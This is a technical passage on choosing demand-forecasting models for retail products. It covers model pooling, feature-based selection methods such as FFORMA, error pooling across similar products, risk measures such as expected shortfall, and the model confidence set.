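Choosing a model by past error uses only periods for which demand is already known. People who choose a forecast by eye also check whether the new forecast resembles the product's history. Petropoulos and Siemsen (2023), in *Forecast Selection and Representativeness*, turned this check into a statistical criterion. It compares a model's forecasts for future periods with actual values from earlier ones, so forecasts can be judged before the demand arrives. They tested it on many time series and report that selecting models this way can improve accuracy.

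The appendix to *Forecast Selection and Representativeness* gives the example of a series that rises by a fixed amount every other period. Say a product sells about 80 units in odd months and 120 in even ones. A forecast that alternates between 80 and 120 looks like the product's sales history, whereas a flat forecast of 100 is right on average but looks nothing like it. Past errors would also reveal the difference, though perhaps not with only two or three noisy test months.

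Representativeness cannot be the only criterion, because the seasonal naive forecast resembles the past perfectly yet was one of the least accurate methods for single customers and products. It is more promising as a check on a model chosen by its past error. Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018) provide some support for mixing the two kinds of evidence in *Judgmental Selection of Forecasting Models*. They found that combining people's choices with those of a statistical rule gave significantly better results than either alone.

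González and Parada (2026), in *An Adaptive Model Selection Framework for Demand Forecasting under Horizon-Induced Degradation*, instead vary the rule by product and horizon. Their selector, AHSIV, works in three steps.

1. It adjusts each model's test error to the horizon that the company needs. If the test covered $h_{\text{test}}$ periods and the plan covers $h$, it multiplies the error by $(h/h_{\text{test}})^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. Going from 4 to 16 periods would double the error. It skips this step for series that change erratically.
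2. It calls a product regular if it sells in at least half of all periods and the standard deviation of its demand is less than 0.7 times the mean.
3. For regular products, it keeps the models that no other model beats on both RMSSE and MAE, then uses bias and percentage error to choose among them. For all other products, it takes the model with the lowest adjusted RMSSE.

González and Parada tested AHSIV with 22 models on 1,354 series, including 650 from M5. It was not statistically significantly better than choosing the model with the lowest adjusted RMSSE for each series. This is not very surprising, because the two rules are identical for irregular products, and when $\alpha$ is the same for every model, the horizon adjustment multiplies all the errors by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

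The test also provides little evidence about failures on single products. The score compares total forecast demand with total actual demand over the horizon, so errors in different periods can cancel. The researchers used only one forecast origin per series and had removed the M5 products with the most intermittent demand. They did not compare AHSIV with a single model for all products or with an average of several models.

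### Averaging the best few models

Averaging two models' forecasts helps a company worried about failures because the averaged forecast's MAE on any product is never higher than the mean of the two models' MAEs. In each period, its absolute error is at most the mean of the two models' absolute errors, and it is smaller when one model forecasts too high and the other too low.

In the earlier example of five products, model A failed on honey, candles and corkscrews. Averaging A's and B's forecasts would give an MAE of at most 22.5 on honey, below the baseline's 25, so the average would not fail there. Its MAE would be at most 21 on candles and 6.5 on corkscrews, just above the baseline's 20 and 5. It might still fail on those two products, but by less than A, whose errors are 28 and 9. The shop would not need to find out which model suits which product to get this improvement.

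How much averaging helps depends on the models. If two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}$$

Averaging the forecasts of two equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces the typical error by 5%. But if the second model's typical error is twice the first's and the correlation is 0.5, the average is 32% worse than the first model alone. A company that averages every forecast its software offers can easily make its forecasts worse in this way.

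Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, recommend pooling, or averaging only the better models for each series. Selecting a single model and averaging all of them are the two extremes of this approach. To form the pool, they sort the models by past error and keep those before the first unusually large jump, a method they call forecast islands. If the errors were 10.0, 10.1, 10.3, 10.4 and 12.5, for example, the last model would be an obvious one to leave out.

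They tested this with 30 versions of exponential smoothing on 2,426 series, about half of them product sales. The table shows errors relative to those from choosing one version by AICc, a common criterion that rewards a close fit to the history and penalises extra parameters. A value below 1 means a lower error than with AICc. All the averages in the table give more weight to models with lower past forecast errors.

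| Approach | All series | 229 products of a manufacturer | 854 products of a supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one by past forecast error | 1.006 | 1.009 | 1.019 |
| Average all 30 | 0.991 | 1.002 | 1.021 |
| Average the best half | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.007 |
| Average the best quarter | 0.983 | 1.002 | 0.994 |
| Forecast islands | 0.987 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

Across all series, every pool beat both choosing one model and averaging all 30. The pools did about 2% better than choosing one by past error. Averaging all 30 with equal weights scored 1.040, worse than choosing one, so a combination had to remove the poor models or give them less weight to do better.

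For the two sets of products, choosing by past error was less accurate than choosing by AICc. This is consistent with the failure of Rule 1, because AICc penalises complexity and Rule 1 did not. The supermarket data also covered only 91 days. The researchers reserved 36 for choosing models and 36 for testing, which left 19 for fitting before the first validation forecast. AICc needs no separate validation period. Weighting all 30 versions by AICc scored 0.991 on both sets of products, slightly better than any of the pools in the table. But AICc can compare only models of the same family, so a company could not use it to choose between exponential smoothing and gradient-boosted trees.

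Kourentzes and colleagues also point out a practical drawback of selection that error measures don't capture. If the chosen model keeps changing, so do the forecasts, which disrupts planning and makes people trust the system less. An average of the models' forecasts changes more gradually, because one model's good or bad month only shifts its weight.

This evidence leaves out many of the products that are hardest to forecast. The researchers used only series with sales in every period, so that all 30 versions would work. They mention earlier work in which combining forecasts brought no apparent benefit for intermittent demand. A retailer with many zeros in most of its product series would have to test pooling on its own products before relying on it.

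## What can similar products show about how a model will do?

A single product has too little history to show reliably which model suits it, and an average over the whole range mixes products that need different models. A group of similar products provides more forecast errors than one product does, and demand patterns within the group are more alike than those across the whole range.

In the earlier example, a true difference in loss of 0.05, with a monthly standard deviation of 0.5, led to the wrong pick 36% of the time after 12 months. If a company is choosing between a model and the baseline, and pools the errors of 20 products on which the model has this advantage, the chance of a wrong pick falls to 6%. The benefit is smaller if the products share shocks. With a correlation of 0.2 between the differences on any two products, the 20 products provide as much information as about four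 independent ones, and the chance is 24%.

Pooling can also mislead, because a model's advantage varies from product to product. If the advantage averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1 across the group, the baseline is truly better on 31% of the products, and a company cannot tell which ones from the group average. It therefore needs to group products on which the model performs similarly. It cannot observe that similarity in advance, so most methods group products by their demand histories instead.

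### Choosing a model from a map of products

Sun and colleagues built a visual tool called DFSeer to help a manufacturer's analysts choose models in this way. It works in six steps.

1. DFSeer runs the company's models to forecast each product's demand for the next month.
2. It standardises every demand history by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that only the shape of the history remains.
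3. It measures the Euclidean distance between each pair of standardised histories, which is the square root of the sum of their squared monthly differences.
4. It draws the histories as points on a flat map, with similar ones close together. Some points are series that need a forecast, and others are series that the models have forecast before, so their accuracy is known. The analyst draws a loop around a cluster of points.
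5. It ranks the models on the selected products by three measures: accuracy, the variance of that accuracy over the last ten months, and applicability. A model is applicable to a product if it is among the *k* most accurate models for it. The analyst sets *k* and the weight of each measure.
6. When the analyst clicks on a product, DFSeer lists the previously forecast series from most to least similar. Next to each, it shows the accuracy of the leading models and four properties of the history, such as its trend and seasonality. The analyst can remove any series that looks too different.

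### Two cases from the manufacturer

Two analysts each used DFSeer to choose a model for August 2018, with monthly data on 1,096 products from January 2015 to November 2018.

In the first case, the top-ranked model was a hand-tuned ARIMA model with additional inputs. It had the highest average accuracy in the selected cluster and was among the five best models for most of the similar products. But its forecasts for two products exceeded a preset limit, so DFSeer flagged them. One of these products was of a type that usually sells in small quantities, but its demand had jumped in June and July. The model had forecast July much better than the other models, but it then extrapolated the jump and forecast abnormally high demand for August.

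The model looked good on the similar products, so they did not reveal this problem. The warning came from a simple limit on the forecast, which a company could apply without any map. Sun and colleagues treat the August forecast as a failure but do not report how much customers ordered that month.

In the second case, two models had almost the same accuracy and variance. One used gradient-boosted trees, and the other used nearest neighbours, a method that forecasts a series from others like it. The analyst saw that the trees' forecasts were consistently lower. Accuracy ignores the direction of errors, so if demand is 100 units a month, a model that always forecasts 90 is exactly as accurate as one that always forecasts 110. Many of the products were components that the factory needed for other products, so the analyst chose the model with the higher forecasts to avoid shortages. Reporting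 each model's average signed error would have shown the same difference without a visual tool.

### The evidence for DFSeer

Four experts who had not helped to design DFSeer then tried it in sessions of about 80 minutes. Two developed forecasting models at the company and two chose among them. They answered nine factual questions about the display, such as which model was most stable, and only one expert made a mistake. All four found the process helpful and said it increased their trust in the chosen model, but they said two of the views were hard to learn. One expert noticed that his choice differed from the others', checked the list of similar series and found that he had selected many dissimilar products. He narrowed the selection and got a more suitable model.

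The interviews are good evidence that specialists can read the display and would like to use it, but not that it leads to better forecasts. Sun and colleagues did not compare the errors, in later months, of the models people chose with DFSeer and the model with the best overall average, so greater trust in the chosen model could be misplaced.

DFSeer also doesn't turn the results for similar products into a probability of failure, so an analyst who sees that a model did badly on four of the ten nearest products has to judge what that means. The ranking depends on the analyst's judgement too. In the first case, the analyst changed the weights after seeing how accurate the models were. Two people can therefore choose different models from the same data, and someone who favours a model can easily find settings that rank it first.

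### Grouping products by class or cluster

Automatic grouping removes some of this freedom. The simplest version gives each of the four demand classes the model that did best on it. Islam and Mohammed's results partly support this, since different methods did best for smooth, erratic and intermittent customers. But Chin and colleagues found the top 20 methods too close to separate across 31 segments of spare parts, so the best model in a class may have come first by chance.

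A company can also let an algorithm form the groups. In their master's project, *Demand Forecasting Strategy for a Water Bottling Company*, Villegas and Huang (2025) used k-means to cluster 5,276 combinations of product, customer and region by mean demand, variability and the share of periods without demand. K-means starts with a chosen number of cluster centres, assigns each combination to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its combinations, and repeats these last two steps until the groups settle. The method produced three clusters, and the company asked for the most stable one to be split by volume.

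| Cluster | Series | Share of volume | Best model in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, high volume | 158 | 63% | Usually exponential smoothing |
| Stable, low volume | 2,137 | 33% | Varied by series |
| Erratic and intermittent | 2,127 | 4% | Varied, with large errors |
| Lumpy | 854 | 0.3% | Not tested |

Villegas and Huang tested up to eight models on five series from each of the first three clusters, over 13 weeks. Using the best model for each series gave a total error of 10.3%, compared with 11.9% for the company's existing software. The best single model had an error of 12.3%, which was worse than the software.

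This is weak evidence for clustering. The improvement came from choosing a model for each series, and the clusters only determined which models were candidates. Villegas and Huang also appear to have chosen the best models on the same 13 weeks they used to score them, so the 10.3% is partly luck. A fair test would have chosen one model per cluster on earlier weeks, then applied it to series that weren't used to make the choice.

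For slow sellers, *Intelligent Routing for Sparse Demand Forecasting* (2025) compares three ways of assigning a model to each series: fixed rules, a LightGBM classifier, and a neural network that reads the raw history. The neural network offered the best balance of accuracy and computing time. Choosing a model for each series improved the forecasts substantially, even though the classifiers made mistakes. This is plausible because the second-best model is often nearly as accurate as the best.

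### Predicting each model's error from features

When models are chosen by cluster, two nearly identical products can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and get different models. An alternative is to describe each series by features, which are numbers calculated from its history, and learn how each model's error changes with them. Similar products then get similar error predictions without anyone defining groups.

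Talagala, Li and Kang (2019) developed a method of this kind in *FFORMPP*. They collected a reference set of monthly, quarterly and yearly series from two older forecasting competitions, M1 and M3, and added 10,000 simulated series for each frequency. They held back the end of every series, fitted all the candidate models to the rest and recorded each model's MASE on the held-back part. From the earlier part they calculated up to 37 features, including the length of the series, the strength of its trend and seasonality, and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. They then fitted a regression to predict all the models' errors at once from these features.

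For a new series, a company calculates the features, predicts every model's error and runs only the models with the lowest predicted errors. It can then use the forecast from the top model or the median of the forecasts from the top four.

Predicting each model's error has an advantage over predicting only which model will be best, because the errors show how much worse the other models are. Talagala and colleagues give the example of a series on which three models have errors of 1.31, 1.30 and 3.4. A classifier trained only on which model was best treats the first and third models as equally wrong, although choosing the first would increase the error by only 0.01. The researchers had run into this problem with an earlier method, FFORMS, which predicts the best model directly.

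A related method, FFORMA, uses the features to combine models. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, trained a model that assigns each forecasting method a weight for each series. According to Li, Li and Kang (2023), in *Forecasting large collections of time series*, it used 42 features and nine methods, and training minimised

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i(F_n)\,L_{ni}$$

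where $F_n$ holds the features of series $n$, $w_i$ is the weight of method $i$, and $L_{ni}$ is that method's error on the series. A series on which all the methods do about equally well hardly affects the training, because moving weight between them barely changes the sum. The weights depend mostly on series where a bad choice is expensive.

Talagala and colleagues compared these methods on the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, which come from fields such as finance, industry and demographics. The table shows average MASE.

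| Approach | 48,000 monthly series | All 100,000 series |
|---|---|---|
| FFORMPP, model with the lowest predicted error | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| FFORMPP, median of the best four | 0.89 | 1.57 |
| FFORMS, predicted best model | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| FFORMA, weighted combination | 0.89 | 1.54 |
| Median of all available models | 0.95 | 1.66 |
| Theta for every series | 0.97 | 1.69 |
| ARIMA for every series | 0.93 | – |
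| Winner of the competition | 0.88 | 1.53 |

Choosing a single model for each series by its predicted error did badly. On monthly series, this gave an error 13% higher than using ARIMA for every series. The features did not predict errors well enough to find the right model for each series. They did help choose a group of models to combine, and the median of the best four had an error 5% lower than the median of all the models (6% on monthly series).

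Some of that gain probably has little to do with similar series. The full set of models included some very poor ones, such as one that treats every series as noise around a fixed level and had a monthly MASE of 4.11. Leaving these out would improve almost any combination. The method also chose mostly the same models each time. ARIMA was among the best four for 89% of the monthly series, and TBATS, a more elaborate form of exponential smoothing, for 83%. Talagala and colleagues do not report the natural comparison, which is to use the same four good models for every series.

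Accuracy also depends heavily on the reference set. When the regression was trained only on the 2,045 real monthly series, the MASE on M4's monthly series was 1.47. Adding the simulated series cut it to 0.89. A company with a few hundred products may therefore have too few examples to train on, and simulated series help only if they resemble its products. Talagala and colleagues plotted the features of the reference set against those of the M4 series and found a few M4 series outside the reference set's range, for example because they were unusually long. A company can use the same plot to find products for which the predicted errors would be unreliable.

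None of these results is specific to product demand. Li and colleagues describe a version of FFORMA for intermittent demand that uses nine features, including how irregular demand is and whether the product seems to be dying out. It scores models by RMSSE, which does not reward forecasts of zero. This version improved both point and quantile forecasts.

They also describe a feature that needs no long history, which is how much the candidate forecasts disagree. For a combination with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1,

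$$\text{MSE}_{\text{combined}} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{MSE}_i - \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j D_{ij}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $D_{ij}$ is the mean squared difference between forecasts $i$ and $j$. If two forecasts each have an MSE of 100 and their mean squared difference is 80, their plain average has an MSE of 100 − 0.25 × 80 = 80. The disagreement is known before any demand arrives, which makes it useful for products with only a few months of sales.

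### Recent selection methods

Much of the recent work is about choosing among pretrained time series models. *TimeRouter* (2026) describes a system that scores each model for each input, using the recent history, the models' past errors and their forecasts. It can fall back on an average of the forecasts, weighted toward models with lower past errors. *The Complexity Router* (2026) describes how to choose before running any model, using features that take little compute to calculate, and explains when this is worthwhile.

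*Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) is closer to retail. It trains a neural network by trial and error to choose forecasting models and tests the network on two databases of grocery sales. The paper concludes that automatic selection is viable but warns that training the selector and all the candidate models takes a lot of computing power and could significantly raise a company's costs.

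*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the method most relevant to failures on single products. Before a single global model issues a forecast, the method predicts whether the error is likely to be large. It does not choose between models. The predictor learns from features of the recent history, and its target is the error's percentile rank, which does not depend on the product's sales volume. A planner could use such a warning to switch to the baseline or check the forecast by hand.

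It is still unclear how well any selector works outside its training data. *Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning* (2025) calls selection that carries over to new models and data sets an open challenge. A retailer that adds a model to its software would often have to retrain the selector.

### Blending a product's error with its group's

A company does not have to choose between a product's own results and its group's. It can take a weighted average and give the product's own results more weight as its history grows. Let $d_i$ be the model's average error minus the baseline's on product $i$ over $n$ months, and $d_g$ the average difference in the group. The blended estimate is

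$$\hat{d}_i = w\,d_i + (1-w)\,d_g, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+\varphi}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the monthly differences on one product, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true differences between products in the group. The more the products truly differ, the smaller $\varphi$ is and the sooner a product's own results outweigh the group's average.

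In the example at the start of this section, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.1, so $\varphi$ is 25. Suppose the model has beaten the baseline by 0.05 on average in the group but trailed it by 0.15 on one product.

| Months of history | Weight on the product's own result | Blended difference |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19% | −0.01 |
| 12 | 32% | +0.01 |
| 24 | 49% | +0.05 |
| 60 | 71% | +0.09 |

If a model does poorly on a product for six months, the best guess is still that it is slightly better than the baseline, because chance can easily produce a bad half-year. If the results stay that poor for two years, the company should treat the product as one where the model is likely failing.

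We can also calculate how much blending helps. Suppose that the company chooses between the model and the baseline for each product in a large group, that all variation is normally distributed, and that the monthly differences are independent. The next table shows how much each approach lowers the average scaled error compared with using the baseline everywhere.

| Months of history | Follow the group's average | Follow the product's own result | Follow the blend |
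|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| 12 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| 48 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Choosing the best model for every product would lower the error by 0.070. The blend does best with short histories, but even then it has only a small lead, and after four years it has almost no advantage over the product's own result. When forecasts overlap, $n$ should be lower than the number of months.

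### When group information helps

Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, tested the same kind of weighting on more than 19,000 intermittent series from five public data sets. They pooled demand rather than model errors. For each product, they estimated how often demand occurs and how large it is when it does, and pulled both estimates towards the group's average using a weight of the form $n/(n+\varphi)$. They compared the forecasts with those from the same method without pooling.

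The group helped most when each product had little history. With only six months per product, leaving out the group raised the forecast error by 5% on one monthly data set (Auto) and by 12% on another (RAF). With the full history, the difference was about 1%. Nearly all of the benefit came from better estimates of how often demand occurs, rather than its size.

A short history was not enough to make the group useful. On a sample of daily M5 series, using the group changed the error by between −1.4% and +0.1%, however much history Bai and Chu removed. Even with 28 days of sales, a typical product's own data had a weight above 80%, so the group had little influence. On Carparts, another monthly data set, leaving out the group lowered the error by 2.2% with the full history. A company comparing ways of pooling should therefore also test using no group.

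Dividing the products into finer groups barely reduced the error. Bai and Chu compared a single group of all products with the four demand classes and with up to six clusters formed by an algorithm. On four of the five data sets, simulations suggested that even the true clusters would lower the error by no more than 0.6%, and the actual gains were no larger. On the fifth, Carparts, better clusters could have lowered the error by about 2%, but the algorithm did not find them.

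Small groups have a statistical cost, which explains part of this result. To calculate $\varphi$, a company has to estimate how much products truly differ. It does so by taking the variance of the products' average results and subtracting the part that noise would produce. When the result is zero or less, the method assumes that the products are all alike and gives each one the group's average. Bai and Chu show that for a group of $m$ products the probability of this is roughly

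$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{2}}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\right)$$

In the running example, with 12 months of history, the company would miss a real difference 8% of the time with a group of 40 products and 25% of the time with a group of ten.

Many companies give recent months more weight because a model's performance can change. As a result, the group's results always affect the estimate for a single product. If each month counts 5% less than the month after it, the effective number of months never exceeds 20. With $\varphi$ at 25, a product's own results would then never get more than 44% of the weight, even after decades of sales. Relying on the group this much improves the estimate if the group is a good guide to the product, but makes it worse otherwise.

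These findings may not carry over fully to the errors of forecasting models. How often a product sells is fairly stable, whereas the difference between two models' errors is usually small and noisy. A product's own results are therefore less reliable for comparing models, and the group's results may be more useful, but only if the models' relative accuracy is similar across the group.

### Do similar histories lead to similar errors?

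All of these methods assume that a model that did well on similar histories will also do well on this product. It might not, because next month's error depends on events that are not in the history, such as a promotion or a new competitor. The similarity measure may also ignore the properties that make a product hard to forecast.

Standardising histories, as DFSeer does, discards both a product's volume and the size of its swings relative to that volume. Suppose one product sells 10, 20, 30 and 20 units in four months and another sells 100, 101, 102 and 101. After standardisation, both histories become −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0, so the distance between them is zero. Yet a forecast of average demand would have a WAPE of 25% on the first product and 0.5% on the second. MASE or the ratio of a model's error to the baseline's makes more sense for comparing models on such neighbours, because these measures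 are also scaled by the product's own variation. Even then, a slow seller's swings may be pure noise, while the same shape in a fast seller is a real seasonal pattern.

Noise also makes unrelated products look similar. The squared Euclidean distance between two standardised histories of $n$ months with correlation $r$ is $2n(1-r)$, so the nearest products are the most highly correlated ones. Two products with the same underlying pattern will have a correlation of about 0.5 if half of the variation in each history is independent noise. DFSeer's histories before August 2018 were up to 43 months long. Among 1,095 other products with entirely random demand, the best match would also have a correlation of about 0.5 over 43 months, and about 0.8 over 12 months. The nearest neighbours of a product with a short history may therefore have nothing in common with it.

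Kang, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021), in *Déjà vu*, provide the best evidence on how these choices affect results. They forecast 3,830 yearly, quarterly and monthly series without a forecasting model. For each one, they searched the M4 data for series with similar histories and used the median of their later values as the forecast. Before searching, they removed seasonality, smoothed each series and divided it by its last value.

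They compared Euclidean distance with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time so that a peak in March can match one in April. The table shows average MASE.

| Number of similar series | Euclidean distance | Dynamic time warping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.682 | 1.659 |
| 10 | 1.465 | 1.446 |
| 100 | 1.427 | 1.413 |
| 500 | 1.421 | 1.411 |
| 1,000 | 1.424 | 1.416 |

The number of similar series mattered much more than the distance measure. Using 100 similar series instead of one cut the error by about 15%, while using time warping instead of Euclidean distance cut it by only about 1% and took 27 times as long on monthly data. Removing seasonality and smoothing the data also helped, cutting the error on monthly series from 1.153 to 0.932 with 500 similar series. Part of that gain comes from adding each series' own seasonal pattern back to the forecast rather than from better matches.

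A company cannot copy the figure of 500 without considering how many series it has. Kang and colleagues searched 48,000 monthly series, so 500 was about 1% of them. DFSeer's map shows 3,288 series, and 1% of those is 33. A larger group would soon include series that are not similar at all.

The scaling method also changes which products count as similar. Dividing by the last value, as Kang and colleagues did, turns the two histories above into (0.5, 1, 1.5, 1) and (0.99, 1, 1.01, 1), which are clearly different. But this method fails when the last value is zero, as it often is for slow sellers. Kang and colleagues say their approach is unsuitable for intermittent demand as it stands.

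Their forecasts were about as accurate as automatically selected exponential smoothing on monthly series, and averaging the two was more accurate than using either alone. Similar histories therefore contain useful information about future demand, but this doesn't show that a given model will have similar errors on them. FFORMPP comes closer to testing that. Its predicted errors were too imprecise to choose one model per series, but good enough to help choose four.

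A company can test on its own products whether a model's results on similar products predict its results on a given one. It picks a past date, finds each product's neighbours using only earlier data, and calculates how much better or worse than the baseline the model did on those neighbours before that date. It then checks how well this figure predicts the model's advantage on the product itself in later months. The figure should predict better than both the average over all products and the average over a random group of the same size. If it does no better than the random group's average, choosing neighbours by similarity hasn't improved the prediction.

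## How can the risk of a choice be put into numbers?

Suppose a company must choose between two models for a product with little history. It has tested both models on 20 similar products. The table shows each model's error divided by the baseline's.

| Number of products | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| Mean of all 20 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

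Model A has the lower mean error, and its lead is larger by the geometric mean (0.83 against 0.90). But its error is twice the baseline's on two products, while Model B beats the baseline on all 20 products. Which model is riskier depends on how the company measures risk.

### Five measures of risk

| Measure | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error | How large will the error be on average? | 0.88 | 0.90 |
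| Variance over time | How much will the error change from month to month? | – | – |
| Mean regret | How much accuracy does the choice give up compared with the hindsight best? | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Probability of failure | How likely is the model to do worse than the baseline? | 10% | 0% |
| Mean error in the worst 10% | How large is the error on the products where the model does worst? | 2.00 | 0.90 |

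The expected error is the right measure if a gain on one product makes up for a loss on another. A has a mean error of 0.88. Compared with the baseline, the 18 products where A does better lower the mean by 0.22, and the two where it fails raise it by 0.10. B lowers the mean by 0.10 and does no worse than the baseline on any product.

Calculating the variance over time requires each month's error, which the example leaves out. Suppose two other models both have an average error of 10 units over six months. One has monthly errors of 9, 11, 10, 10, 9 and 11, and the other has errors of 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 and 38. A planner can set a sensible safety stock for the first model but not for the second. But a low variance does not make a model safe, because a model that misses by 30 units every month has a variance of zero.

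Regret compares the chosen model with the other candidates. If $e_i(m)$ is the error of model $m$ on product $i$, the regret from choosing model $a$ is

$$R_i(a) = e_i(a) - \min_m e_i(m)$$

A's regret is zero on 14 products, 0.05 on four and 1.10 on two. B's is 0.20 on 14 products and zero on the other six. Mean regret always ranks models in the same order as mean error on the same products, because the amount subtracted does not depend on the chosen model. The largest regret adds information that mean error does not provide, since B's regret never exceeds 0.20 on any product, while A's reaches 1.10. Regret can be zero on a product where every candidate fails, so a company should not use it alone.

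The probability of failure ignores how badly a model fails. A's failure share would still be 10% if its ratio on the two bad products were 1.01 instead of 2.00. The mean error in the worst cases covers that gap. Cerqueira and colleagues borrowed this measure for *ModelRadar* from financial risk analysis, where its name is expected shortfall. If the chosen share contains $k$ products, and $e_{(1)}, e_{(2)}, \dots$ are the errors from largest to smallest, it is

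$$\text{Expected shortfall} = \frac{e_{(1)} + e_{(2)} + \dots + e_{(k)}}{k}$$

With 20 products and a share of 10%, this measure is the average of the two largest errors. Raising the share to 20% lowers A's figure from 2.00 to 1.48, because the average then includes two products on which A narrowly beat the baseline. The company should therefore set the share before comparing the models.

### How certain is a failure share of 10%?

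Two failures in 20 products are weak evidence about the next product. The exact 95% interval for the true failure share runs from 1% to 32%. If the true share were 32%, a sample of 20 would contain two or fewer failures only about 2.5% of the time, and two or more would be about as rare if the true share were 1%. B had no failures, but its interval runs from 0% to 17%, so we cannot conclude from these data that B is safe or even that it fails less often than A.

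These intervals assume that the products fail independently. If failures on any two products have a correlation of only 0.05, 20 products provide about as much information as ten independent ones. One failure among ten independent products gives an interval from 0.3% to 45%. More products help if they really are similar. With 20 failures among 200 independent products, the interval would be about 6% to 15%.

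A's lead in mean error is even less certain. A's ratios vary so much between products that their mean has a standard error of 0.09, more than four times A's lead of 0.02. Each ratio is also estimated from a limited number of months, so A may actually be worse than the baseline on the four products where it scored 0.95.

### A bootstrap over products and months

The binomial interval works only for a count of failures. A bootstrap, which resamples the errors from a rolling-origin test, gives an interval for any of the five measures and can allow for products that move together.

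1. Run the test for both models and the baseline on the same products and dates, and store every error.
2. Draw 20 products at random from the 20, with repeats allowed.
3. Divide the test months into blocks of consecutive months, each at least as long as the forecast horizon. Draw as many blocks as there are, again with repeats, and use the same blocks for every product.
4. For each drawn product, divide the sum of the model's errors over the drawn months by the sum of the baseline's. Calculate the chosen risk measure from these ratios.
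5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Drawing whole blocks keeps overlapping forecasts together, so the bootstrap does not treat them as independent. Using the same blocks for every product preserves shared shocks. If a bad winter hurt a model on all 20 products, a resample contains that winter for all of them or for none.

When we resample only the products in the example, the interval for A's failure share is 0% to 25%. A has the lower mean error in 62% of the resamples, so the evidence that it has the better average is weak.

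The bootstrap's upper limit of 25% is lower than the exact interval's 32% because the bootstrap tends to understate the risk when there are few failures to resample. It also tends to do so when there are few blocks of time to resample. If 24 test months form four blocks of six months, there are only 35 combinations of blocks to draw, and none contains a kind of month that the test period lacked.

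With so few blocks, a t-test on the block averages is a simple alternative. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, recommend it for comparing two models' average errors. If $\bar d_k$ is the average difference between the models' errors in block $k$, and $\bar d$ is the mean of the $K$ block averages, the statistic is

$$S_K = \frac{\sqrt{K}\;\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar d_k - \bar d)^2}}$$

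The tester compares the t statistic with a t distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, where $K$ is the number of blocks. Suppose the averages in four blocks are −0.06, −0.02, −0.05 and +0.01. Their mean is −0.03 and the statistic is −1.90. With three degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.15, so the model is not clearly better, even though it did better in three of the four blocks.

Zhu and Timmermann simulated two forecasts that were equally accurate on average, with strongly skewed noise and 100 test periods. In one typical setting, a Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level found a difference 16% of the time, even with a standard correction for errors that depend on one another. The block test, with two blocks, found one 5% of the time. With only two blocks, however, the statistic must exceed 12.7 to be significant, which would require a very large and steady difference.

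*Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) proposes two tests for comparing two forecasters across many series. The first tests whether they are equally accurate on average over all series, and the second tests whether they are equally accurate within every group of series. Both allow the series to move together. The paper applies the tests to economic forecasts by the OECD and the IMF, but a company could use the second on groups of similar products.

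### The model confidence set

A company with ten candidate models can use the procedure in *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) to find which of them could still be the best. The procedure removes models one at a time.

1. Start with all the models.
2. Test whether all the models still in the set have the same expected error.
3. If the test rejects this, remove the model with the worst result and return to step 2.
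4. If the test does not reject it, stop. The remaining models form the model confidence set.

To run the test, the company subtracts the mean error of all the models still in the set from each model's average error, and divides this difference by its standard error. The largest result is the test statistic, and the model that produced it is the one to remove. Because different models' errors tend to be correlated, the statistic has no standard distribution, so the company estimates the critical value by bootstrapping blocks of months.

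If every test uses a 5% level, the final set contains the best model with at least 95% probability in large samples. Repeated testing does not weaken this guarantee, because the procedure can remove the best model only by wrongly rejecting equality, and it stops at the first test that does not reject.

Each model also gets a p-value, the highest from any test up to and including the one that removes it. Hansen and colleagues give an example in which the first seven tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.11. At the 5% level, the procedure removes four models and stops at the fifth test. At the 10% level, it removes six. The sixth model's own test gave 0.04, but the model gets a p-value of 0.07 because the procedure removes it only if the fifth test also rejects. A model's p-value is not the probability that it is the best model.

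The size of the set shows how much information the data contain about which model is best. Hansen and colleagues applied the procedure to forecasts of American inflation. Few models remained in an early period when inflation was volatile, but the data from a later, calmer period were much less informative. The choice of naive forecast also mattered. One that repeated the last month's inflation rate never made the set, while one that used the past year's rate had the lowest squared error in the later period. A company that compares its models with only one naive forecast could easily pick a weak benchmark.

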